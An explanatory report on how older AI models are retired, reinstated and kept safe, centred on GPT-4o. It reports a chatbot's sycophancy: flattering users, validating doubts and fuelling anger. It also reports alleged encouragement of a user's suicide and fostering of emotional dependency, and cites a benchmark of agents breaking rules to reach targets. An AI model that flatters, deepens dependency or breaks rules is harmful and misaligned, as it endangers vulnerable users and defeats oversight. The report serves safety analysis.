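# Keeping older AI models safe after newer ones replace them

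## What happens to an AI model when a newer one replaces it

When a company releases a new AI language model, it usually keeps the old one in service for months, and sometimes for years, because other firms have built software on it or because some users prefer it. A legacy model is one that remains in service after its developer has released a successor and recommends using the successor instead. Developers eventually retire most legacy models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in *Model deprecations* that it retires older models to free capacity for new ones, and in *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* that it has deprecated most of its models around a year after release.

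In the meantime, the developer applies its newest protections and its launch tests to the successor first. That leaves open which of the newer safeguards reach a legacy model and who still tests it.

The best-known case is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles text, images and sound. Its first dated version is from 13 May 2024. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back for paying subscribers after they objected, as The Decoder recounted in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again for most users on 13 February 2026. Other companies' software can still use it until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining text versions.

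### Versions, names and the places a model runs

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to a message. Releasing a successor doesn't change the file. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of models it retires, so those models still exist, and the company has said it hopes to make them available to the public again at some point.

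Several versions of a model often share one name. A snapshot is a dated version that is meant to stay unchanged. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* developer page lists three, from May, August and November 2024. An alias is a name without a date, which the model's developer can point to a different snapshot. The alias "gpt-4o" points to the August 2024 snapshot. According to a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, it pointed to the May snapshot until about a month after the August one came out. Software that used "gpt-4o" then began to get a different model, even though no one had changed the software.

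DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has served several successive model versions under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) cites this case in a survey of nine developers. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. None published anything that would let outsiders confirm that the model answering requests is the one described in the safety documents, so customers have to take a developer's word that a snapshot is unchanged.

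People reach a model in two main ways. In a chat product such as ChatGPT, the developer runs everything from the text box to the reply. Through an API (application programming interface), other companies' software sends requests to an address, called the endpoint, and names the model to use. The developer decides separately how long to offer a model through each. When OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, it said that nothing would change in the API for the time being. A few months earlier, VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* had reported that OpenAI would retire "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name for the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI had then set no date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT itself.

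Retirement also affects chat and API users differently. In ChatGPT, old conversations continue with a newer model (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), but an API request that names a retired model fails. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines thousands of code changes that moved applications off retired models, drawn from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. In 94% of the applications, programmers had written the model's name directly into the source code, and an estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date. Some of the applications were idle, so not every late change was a repair. But one programmer found that a breed-identification feature had been returning "Golden Retriever" every time because the code had hidden the error. Removing a model from the API can break other people's products, which helps explain why a model can remain there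 for almost a year after its chat version is retired.

### Active, legacy, deprecated, shut down

OpenAI labels each model in its API as active, deprecated or shutdown. As late as August 2026, its *Deprecations* page also defined "legacy" models as those that no longer received updates, but the company had removed that definition by November. Anthropic still uses four terms for the status of its models.

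| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Customers can use the model, and OpenAI has announced no retirement | Anthropic fully supports and recommends the model |
| Legacy | Definition dropped in 2026: the model gets no more updates, and customers should expect its deprecation | The model gets no more updates and may face deprecation |
| Deprecated | OpenAI has announced the retirement; the model works until its shutdown date | The model works, but Anthropic no longer recommends it, names a replacement and sets a retirement date |
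| Shutdown or retired | The standard API no longer accepts requests | Requests fail |

Companies don't use these terms consistently. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic defined a deprecated model as one closed to new customers, but it has since dropped that condition. The tables in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* show that Amazon's cloud service uses "Legacy" for models that already have an end date, which Anthropic would call deprecated. OpenAI wrote in a help article that GPT-4o was "deprecated in ChatGPT" on 13 February 2026, but most users lost access to it completely that day. Only business and education customers kept it, inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose), until 3 April.

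It is safer to say which product or API each term refers to, because a model's status can differ between them. A deprecated model still answers requests, but its developer has announced its shutdown. A retired model is one that the developer no longer offers in a given product or API, though it may well run elsewhere. GPT-4o is therefore retired in ChatGPT and deprecated in the API. Between its return in August 2025 and its second removal, it was also a reinstated model, meaning one that a company withdraws from a product and later offers there again. OpenAI tells developers that some of them may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model past its shutdown date.

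The phrase "no more updates" matters most for safety, and neither company explains what it covers. It clearly covers the weights. It may or may not cover the filters around a model, which are separate software.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Suppose a student asks a homework app how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The app adds its standing instructions to the question. Its maker may also run the text through a filter, such as the free moderation tool that OpenAI recommends in *Safety best practices*. The app then sends the question and instructions to OpenAI's endpoint.

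There, a classifier (a program that labels messages or answers) may sort the request by risk. OpenAI describes this step for GPT-5 in its guide *Safety checks*. If something looks suspicious, the company can delay the answer while it runs a further check, and if the request fails that check, the student sees nothing. Otherwise the model computes a reply from its weights, and its training determines whether it refuses, helps, or gives a partial answer. Another classifier may screen the reply before the student sees it. If an organisation keeps sending high-risk requests, OpenAI emails a warning and, usually after seven days, cuts off its access to GPT-5.

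Only the reply itself comes from the weights. Everything else on that path is a system-level safeguard, meaning a protection outside the weights, such as a filter, an account check or the routing of a message to a different model. Changing what the weights do requires further training, which produces a new version, but a developer can change a filter at any time without changing the snapshot's name. Developers sometimes measure the two layers separately. In its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy even without the other safety measures.

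A filter can block the effects of a flaw without removing it from the model's weights. During tests of GPT-4o's voice mode, the model occasionally began imitating the user's voice. OpenAI trained it to use only a few preset voices, but the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) acknowledges that the weakness remained. OpenAI therefore added a classifier that checks the output as the model produces it and ends the conversation if the voice departs from the preset one. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. This protection works only while someone keeps the classifier running and connected to the model.

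Newer filters also protect an older model only if the company connects them to it, and the documentation often names only newer models. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide put the risk-sorting steps under the heading "Safety classifiers for GPT-5 and forward". According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI introduced a monitor that looks for signs of misalignment during long tasks with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Neither text makes clear whether requests to GPT-4o go through the same checks.

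### Tests before launch

Developers look for such flaws by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o for OpenAI between early March and late June 2024. Ten started on early versions still in development, and by the last phase 65 were holding live voice conversations through the iPhone app. They tried to draw out illegal content, false information, private details and much else, and OpenAI turned some of their findings into repeatable, scored tests.

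The results went into a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, usually at launch. GPT-4o's card is dated 8 August 2024, nearly three months after the first text snapshot, and focuses on voice. Developers can revise a card later, as OpenAI did in April 2026 when it updated its GPT-5.5 card to describe safeguards in the API. But most of the results in that card come from tests run outside live traffic, and any such result reflects how people could test the model at the time.

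### Why the risk of an unchanged model changes

A snapshot can stay identical to the last digit and still become more dangerous, or come to look more dangerous, for four reasons.

As attacks spread, an older model can face jailbreaks (ways of wording a request that get a model past its refusals) that its training never included. Someone who invents one in 2026 can try it on a model from 2024. More people also learn about a model's weaknesses over time. OpenAI's testers saw anecdotal signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions made GPT-4o's voice safeguards less reliable. A limited circle knew this in June 2024, and from August anyone could read it in the system card.

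Better tools and prompting can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 19% of the tasks in SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, with the best public scaffolds at the time. A scaffold is the program around a model that lets it run commands, look at the results and try again. The score therefore depends on the 2024 scaffold as well as on GPT-4o. The setup also matters for the hacking exercises behind OpenAI's "low" rating for cybersecurity, in which GPT-4o had up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt and solved 1% of the professional-level challenges. A later scaffold might raise that score a lot or hardly at all, and the old result can't be used to predict which.

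An older model's users change as well. According to OpenAI, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o on a given day by January 2026. That share must be low partly because the company had restored the model only for paying subscribers. But those who remained were hardly a random sample. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back because some users preferred its warmth and conversational style, and The Decoder described people who had grown attached to it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, argues that long use can build habits and expectations around one model that do not carry over to its replacement.

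This effect can be strong. Suppose, for example, that one user in a thousand relies on a model in a way that harms them. If that person stays and 99% of the others move to the successor, about one in eleven of the remaining users is being harmed. The model's answers haven't changed, and fewer people are at risk than if everyone had stayed and more had become dependent. But a safety figure averaged over the original users now badly understates the risk to those who remain.

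Finally, the standard of acceptable behaviour rises. During early tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users speaking to the model as if to a friend, with lines such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed benign and planned further study of emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot that displaces a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The GPT-4o system card contains no score for it. OpenAI later published a separate document on sensitive conversations, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares scores for an August and an October version of GPT-5. For dangerous questions, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions" with GPT-5, a form of training that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits. It reported that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal-based training. An answer from GPT-4o that was good enough in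 2024 can fall short of this newer standard.

A newer model may be less safe in some respects than the one it replaces. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which tested whether a model working on its own would break rules to reach a target. The newer model broke rules less often in five families and more often in four. The two clearest increases were 22.8 percentage points in xAI's Grok line and 14.9 in OpenAI's GPT line.

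## Deciding whether to bring back a withdrawn model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. The next day it promised to bring the model back, and by 12 August every paying user could select it again. By then OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed vulnerable users.

### The removal and return

GPT-4o had been the default model for most ChatGPT users. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described its removal in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. OpenAI's release notes listed it among eight models that would be removed when GPT-5 arrived, and gave no notice period. Once an account had GPT-5, the older models disappeared from its menu. Companies that used the API kept their access.

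On 8 August, OpenAI's staff took questions on Reddit, where the most common complaint was the loss of GPT-4o. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, replied that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan. In a post on X that Willison (2025) quoted the same day, Altman added that OpenAI would watch usage as it considered how long to offer legacy models. He also said that the software that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers each message had been broken for part of 7 August, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the first complaints may therefore have been as much about this fault as about the loss of GPT-4o.

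At first, subscribers had to turn on a setting to see GPT-4o. On 12 August, OpenAI put it back in the menu for all paying users, including businesses and universities, as VentureBeat reported. GPT-5 remained the default. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed GPT-4o again, but didn't give a number of days. OpenAI removed it in February 2026 with 15 days' notice.

The reasons OpenAI gave for bringing back GPT-4o were about what users wanted. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on in their work. In January 2026, OpenAI added that some subscribers had needed more time to move important uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, to another model. Neither explanation was about whether GPT-4o was safe enough to offer again. OpenAI hadn't presented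 the removal as a safety measure either. One of its stated aims for GPT-5 was to spare people from choosing among a confusing list of models, so users who wanted GPT-4o back had little reason to think OpenAI had withdrawn it as unsafe.

### What OpenAI already knew

The clearest warning had come in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them even when doing so was untruthful or bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

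The fault came from the way OpenAI trains its updates. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

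OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the group liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. It later said this was "the wrong call".

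*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers had made many candidate versions. The winner, called HH internally, did best in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and was too eager to keep conversations going.

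OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

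The rollback restored a model with a known flaw. This version, called GG internally, dated from late March. Altman wrote after the episode that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. They say OpenAI kept it because an earlier version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was far less sycophantic than HH, but some of the problem remained after the rollback.

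In May, before restoring a withdrawn model in August, OpenAI committed to treating personality and other behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test results were good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and explain known limitations when it announced updates. It also concluded that no launch is really "small". These commitments were about new versions, and OpenAI did not say whether they covered restored models. The same reasoning applies equally well to restored models, because users encounter the same behaviour whether a model is new or restored.

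The company had also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and to study 981 people who agreed to use it every day for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. Still, the finding means a company can't treat frequent use as a sign that the product is good for someone.

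OpenAI published *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) three days before it removed GPT-4o. In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called such cases rare. It said it was developing tools to detect distress and had worked with more than 90 physicians to write scoring guides for long, complex conversations. That day, it also began reminding people in long sessions to take breaks.

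More evidence appeared over the weekend between Altman's promise and the model's full return. According to Platformer, the Wall Street Journal had analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online since May 2023, and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. Shared conversations are an unrepresentative sample, so the count can't be used to estimate a rate for all users, but it supported OpenAI's admission of a few days earlier.

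Neither Altman's posts announcing GPT-4o's return nor VentureBeat's report mentions a new safety assessment, a new safeguard, or which version of the model came back. The break reminders were already in place, and OpenAI began sending some sensitive messages to other models only in September.

### The Gordon lawsuit

In January 2026, Stephanie Gray sued OpenAI and Altman in Los Angeles over the death of her son, Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man from Colorado. The lawsuit concerns conversations he had with GPT-4o after OpenAI brought it back. Gray alleges that the model encouraged him to take his own life.

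According to the complaint, as described in the Courthouse News article *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide*, Gordon began using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes in 2023 and became emotionally dependent on it in late 2024. He was in therapy and taking medication when the conversations began to deteriorate. In October 2025, according to the complaint, the chatbot turned a children's book he loved into a text that made death seem comforting, although he had told it he did not want to die. He died at the start of November.

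The complaint's account of August is the part most relevant to reinstatement. Gordon allegedly stopped using ChatGPT for several days after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, because he found the new model cold. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes transcripts from the complaint in which he told GPT-4o when it returned that he had "lost something". GPT-4o answered that it had "felt the break" too, and that GPT-5 did not love him the way it did.

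If the transcripts are accurate and representative, GPT-4o strengthened his attachment just after an interruption had weakened it. Even so, the transcripts would not show that bringing the model back caused his death. His dependence had begun months earlier, and nobody can know how he would have fared with GPT-5 or another company's chatbot. The complaint, like most complaints, also quotes exchanges chosen to support its case.

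An OpenAI spokesperson called the man's death "a very tragic situation" and said the company was reviewing the filings, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress, calms conversations and points people towards help, and was working with mental health clinicians.

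Gray's claims include wrongful death, product liability and failure to warn. She is seeking damages and a court order that would require ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when self-harm comes up, and to alert an emergency contact if a user expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could add both protections to GPT-4o without changing its weights, although ending a conversation abruptly could leave a distressed person with nobody to turn to.

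In February 2026 a judge in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined Gray's case against OpenAI with eleven others for joint handling, and paused all twelve until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported combining the cases, but the plaintiffs in two of the other cases opposed it. The joint proceeding is in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, which comes from lawyers for some of the plaintiffs. New claims over GPT-4o were still joining it in late October, IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Families were still pursuing their cases there on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

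### Whether GPT-4o should have returned

Much of the case for restoring GPT-4o is that people lost it suddenly. One Reddit user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, wrote that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, thought ChatGPT should be more careful about personal advice, but saw an ethical problem in changing it without warning, since people who already rely on it for that advice may suffer. Platformer, whose author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, argued that people should get at least several months to move to another model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

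That is a good argument for a transition period, but a weaker one for the return OpenAI announced, which had no end date. Platformer's exception also seems too narrow, because a model could seriously harm a small number of users without causing a catastrophe. Its developer might then have good reason to withdraw it faster or restrict what it does during the transition.

Other people had built work around GPT-4o. Willison quotes a user who relied on it for creative collaboration, roleplay and other long exchanges, and who found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work. Better scores on coding or reasoning would not help this person much. GPT-4o was still available through the API, but most ChatGPT subscribers don't write software, and Willison expected some of them to move to chat apps that other companies had built on the API. This gives OpenAI a safety reason to restore the model, because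 it can show break reminders and add other protections in ChatGPT but controls much less in someone else's app.

The argument that users should be free to choose is older than ChatGPT. In 2020, OpenAI employees disagreed over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to offer chatbot companions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. User choice should count in deciding whether to bring back a model, since many people used GPT-4o without harm and could judge for themselves which model wrote better stories. But it should count for less when the product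 encourages the attachment that makes someone want to keep using it. People also need to know what they are choosing. OpenAI had described GPT-4o's weakness in a blog post, but a warning beside the model's name would be much better.

Opponents of a return could point out that OpenAI had just acknowledged that GPT-4o could fail to recognize delusion and dependency, and that its replacement was designed to flatter people less. The company could answer that the failures were rare and that an untested replacement might bring its own problems. This was a reasonable point in August 2025, because the outside comparisons of the two models that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe came later. But OpenAI could still have tested GPT-4o for the failures it had named, since the model was unchanged and available throughout.

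The people who came back were also self-selected, and some of them felt close to GPT-4o. In January 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Harrison Dupré points out that this came to hundreds of thousands of people, given a reported 800 million weekly users. A small group can be easier to protect, because a company can monitor one model's users closely and contact them before it changes anything. But the company has to do this deliberately, because averages for the whole product would hide the group's problems.

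The weakest part of OpenAI's decision was its plan to let usage help determine how long GPT-4o stayed. Four months earlier, the company had released HH because people liked it and returned to it, then found that they were partly responding to flattery. A count of users can't show whether people kept using GPT-4o because it helped them with their work or because they had become dependent on it.

A company shouldn't judge a model's safety by how often people come back to it, because commercial pressure makes that measure harder to trust. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had brought back GPT-4o two months earlier, so these messages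 don't explain that decision.

On balance, OpenAI had good reason to give people time to leave GPT-4o, including people who were attached to it, but much less reason to offer the model indefinitely to every subscriber before checking the faults the company had described.

### Keeping a retired model available

Anthropic's users had also become attached to a model. On 2 August 2025, five days before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, about 200 people held a funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse, after Anthropic had shut off access to older models. Platformer reports that one speaker wondered whether everything about them came from listening to Claude 3 Sonnet.

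Anthropic later kept another model of that generation, Claude Opus 3, available after officially retiring it. Continued access can spare users the sudden loss that led to the GPT-4o protests, but the model may still be unsafe, so its developer has to decide which newer filters to connect and when to test it again. Anthropic hopes to make other retired models public again, and it would have to make these decisions for each one.

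### A reinstatement checklist

The questions below come from the return of GPT-4o and the April 2025 rollback. They are not an industry standard. A developer could answer most of them in a few paragraphs when it announces a model's return.

| Before a model returns | GPT-4o in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Which exact version is coming back? | Altman's posts called it only "4o" |
| What faults does the developer know about, and has it tested this version for them? | OpenAI had named missed signs of delusion and dependency; the announcements mention no new test |
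| Which safeguards will work from the first day? | Break reminders were running; tools to detect distress were still in development |
| Who will get the model, and will they have to ask for it? | Subscribers first had to turn on a setting; from 12 August all paying users saw it in the menu |
| When will access end, and what would end it sooner? | OpenAI set no date and said it would watch usage; Altman's posts name no safety problem that would lead to removal |
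| How much warning will users get before it goes? | Altman promised "plenty of notice" without a number of days |

OpenAI could have given better answers and still brought GPT-4o back in the same week for people who needed it for their work. It already had a setting that limited the model to subscribers who looked for it, and could have kept that limit while it tested the model for sycophancy and for missed signs of delusion. It could also have published an end date several months away and said which test results or reports of harm would bring that date forward.

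## Finding every place where an older model still runs

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu in February 2026, but in late November other companies' software could still use two of its snapshots and several speech versions through the API. Microsoft planned to keep running until October 2027 the copies that customers had fine-tuned on their own examples. Anyone who wants to protect, test or retire an older model needs a list of every place it runs, because a filter that OpenAI adds in one place may not apply in the others.

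### How to make the list

The developer can start by finding out which companies run a copy of the model's weights. For GPT-4o, these include OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. There may now be others. Microsoft used to have exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's API through its cloud, but an agreement of 27 April 2026 lets OpenAI sell through any cloud, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

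For each company, the developer then notes every name that leads to the model, including aliases and the names of audio versions and fine-tuned copies, and every product that uses one of those names. Outside apps are the hardest part because the developer knows which customer sent a request but may not know what the customer's app does or who uses it.

A customer starts from its own software instead. Searching the source code for the model's name will find many uses, since programmers usually write it there, but the customer has to check settings pages and scheduled jobs separately. OpenAI also lets customers request a list of models through the API, with a shutdown date for any model that has one. Azure offers a similar list, which a customer has to request separately for each subscription and region.

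Microsoft uses "Deprecated" in two senses for Azure models. In its documentation, the word describes a model that existing customers can still use. In its API, the same model is labeled "Deprecating", and "Deprecated" is used only for models that no longer work. A script that searches the API for "Deprecated" would therefore miss the older models that are still running.

Some uses have no obvious owner. Private DevOps, a firm that manages cloud systems, warns about internal tools and trial projects that nobody has touched for a year. The firm sells help with this problem, but Microsoft similarly advises giving every AI application a named owner and every deployment (a model that a customer has set up under its own account) a retirement tracker.

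The owner of a small website may never have chosen a model. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns that website plugins may run on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI will shut down on the same day as GPT-4o. If the plugin's maker chose the model, the site's owner may have to ask which one it is.

The table sets out the usual routes and who controls each one.

| Route | Who operates it | Who can change its safeguards |
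|---|---|---|
| Menu in a chat product | The developer | The developer |
| Custom assistant, such as a custom GPT | The developer | The developer; the assistant's maker can change its instructions |
| Dated snapshot in the API | The developer | The developer, around the model; the app's maker, inside the app |
| Alias in the API | The developer | The same people; the developer can also point the alias to a safer snapshot |
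| Audio or transcription version | The developer or a cloud company | The operator and the app's maker, though a filter for text may not work on sound |
| Fine-tuned copy | The developer or a cloud company | The operator; the customer can also train the copy again |
| Cloud service | The cloud company | The cloud company and its customer; the developer needs the cloud company's help |
| Dedicated capacity | The developer, for one customer | The developer, within the terms of the contract |
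| Third-party app | The app's maker, through one of the routes above | The app's maker for its own filters, and the operator for the rest |

### GPT-4o's closing dates

OpenAI's November 2026 list confirms the API shutdown dates that were still upcoming at the time. It omits models OpenAI had already shut down, so the earlier API dates below come from a June version of the list. The ChatGPT dates come from OpenAI's help article.

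| Where GPT-4o ran | Closing date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's model menu | 13 February 2026 |
| "chatgpt-4o-latest" in the API | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs in business and education workspaces | 3 April 2026 |
| Preview versions for audio and live speech | 7 May 2026 |
| Preview version for web search | 23 July 2026 |
| May 2024 snapshot | 23 October 2026 |
| August and November 2024 snapshots, and copies fine-tuned from them at OpenAI | 14 January 2027 |
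| "gpt-4o-audio" and "gpt-4o-realtime" | 20 January 2027 |
| "gpt-4o-transcribe", including the version that tells speakers apart | 26 February 2027 |
| November 2024 snapshot on Azure | 1 October 2026 in Microsoft's June schedule, but possibly extended |
| Copies fine-tuned on Azure | 1 October 2027 |
| Dedicated capacity from OpenAI | By private arrangement |

VentureBeat gave 16 February as the closing date for "chatgpt-4o-latest", but OpenAI gave 17 February, as does endoflife.date, a tracker that volunteers can edit. The tracker is useful for a quick check, but it lists only one closing date for GPT-4o and so omits the earlier one for the May snapshot. It also leaves out preview models and other companies' services, and has no entry for "gpt-4o-audio" or "gpt-4o-realtime".

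OpenAI's November entry for GPT-4o lists the two remaining snapshots but not the alias "gpt-4o". The alias points to the August snapshot, so requests that use it will presumably fail on 14 January too, unless OpenAI first points the alias to another model, which customers shouldn't count on.

Shutdown dates can also change. In June, OpenAI planned to shut down the March 2025 version of "gpt-4o-mini-tts", which turns text into speech, on 23 July 2026. By November, it had moved the date to 6 January 2027. An inventory that still used the earlier date would have listed this model as gone while it was still running.

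Names are an unreliable guide to which models a product uses. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it said that ChatGPT's voice and image features would not change. Both used a base model similar to GPT-4o's, but the company described them as different models from the text version. Someone searching for "GPT-4o" could easily miss these related models, and couldn't assume on finding them that they shared all of the text model's faults. A flaw from the common base might be in all of them, but a flaw from later training might be in only one, so the developer has to test each model separately.

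### How a repaired product can coexist with an unrepaired snapshot

A developer can fix a model's fault in its own product but leave it in place elsewhere. During the sycophancy episode of April 2025, OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's system prompt in ChatGPT. Apps that use the API have their own system prompts, so this kind of fix doesn't reach them. A fix to the weights goes into a new snapshot and leaves the old one unchanged.

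GPT-5 is a clearer example. OpenAI trained the October 2025 version to respond better in sensitive conversations than the August version. The Decoder's *Microsoft expands Azure AI Foundry with new OpenAI models* reported that October that Azure was getting "security improvements" for GPT-5-chat-latest, the model's chat version.

Azure kept both versions. The retirement schedule Microsoft published in June 2026 lists "gpt-5-chat" twice, dated 7 August and 3 October 2025, both with a retirement date of 29 June 2026. An app that stayed on the August version until then would have gone almost nine months without the October changes. Its users would have had no obvious way to know, since both versions share a name and the app's maker may have told them only that it used GPT-5.

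The match is somewhat uncertain because The Decoder does not say which dated version contained the improvements. Only the name and the timing link them to Microsoft's October version. Microsoft also labelled both versions as previews, and it reserves the right to change a preview model's weights. It seems unlikely that Microsoft repaired the August version while also offering the October one, but its schedule doesn't rule that out.

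Similar names also confuse customers. Lu (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum why two official pages gave different retirement dates for GPT-5. A Microsoft moderator replied that GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat are different models. An inventory therefore needs each version's full name and date, copied exactly from the operator's system.

### Why customers stay on one version

Customers pin a model when they name a dated snapshot in their requests or, on Azure, turn off automatic upgrades. They often have good reasons. A company may have spent weeks testing its app with one version, and a different version could change the answers, cost and speed. Private DevOps mentions teams that want their test results to stay comparable, and others that need formal approval for every software change. A tool that answers legal questions from a fixed set of documents might do worse with a newer model that reasons more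 freely and goes beyond them.

Pinning also makes safety testing more useful. If a hospital tests a chatbot for dangerous advice on Monday and the developer moves the alias to another model on Tuesday, the hospital's results apply to a model it no longer uses.

Customers with strict rules about where their data may go, who may well include hospitals and government bodies, can be among the last to get a safer model. Microsoft releases new models first to deployments that can process requests in any region of the world, and last to those that keep all processing in one region. It adds newer models to these single-region deployments as older ones retire and free up capacity.

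A customer who pins a model version gets none of the improvements from later training. Microsoft says that it keeps the weights of models in general release fixed, and that its security patches do not affect the models' outputs. By that description, a patch can protect the servers but can't make a model's answers safer. For safer answers, the customer has to wait for a new version and then choose to move to it, or rely on filters around the old one.

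Pinning can also turn a planned change into a rushed one. On Azure, a deployment with upgrades turned off stops working on the model's retirement date. If nobody has tested a replacement by then, the app's maker has to choose between a broken product and an untested model, either of which could hurt users who rely on the app.

Automatic upgrades avoid the outage, but the app's instructions and filters may work badly with the new model even if they worked well with the old one. Upgrades also don't always improve safety.

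Customers can sensibly use pinning to control when a change happens, but it is a poor way to avoid changes altogether. A customer can pin one snapshot, test each new one within a few weeks of its release, and set its own deadline for moving well before the operator's. Microsoft recommends a written upgrade policy for each deployment and a tested fallback. The maker of an app that talks to people in distress should probably move sooner when a new version handles those conversations better.

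### How cloud companies treat old versions

Microsoft has the most detailed rules. When it puts a model into general release, it sets a retirement date 18 months later. After 12 months it closes the model to new customers, but existing customers can keep using it and create new deployments. Microsoft defines existing customers by subscription, so a new subscription at the same company doesn't get access. The usual replacement becomes available about 90 days before the old model retires.

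When a model reaches its last day, Microsoft switches most pay-as-you-go deployments to a newer model, region by region. A customer can choose to switch as soon as a new default version appears, wait until the old version expires, or refuse upgrades. Customers who reserve a fixed amount of capacity have to make the switch themselves.

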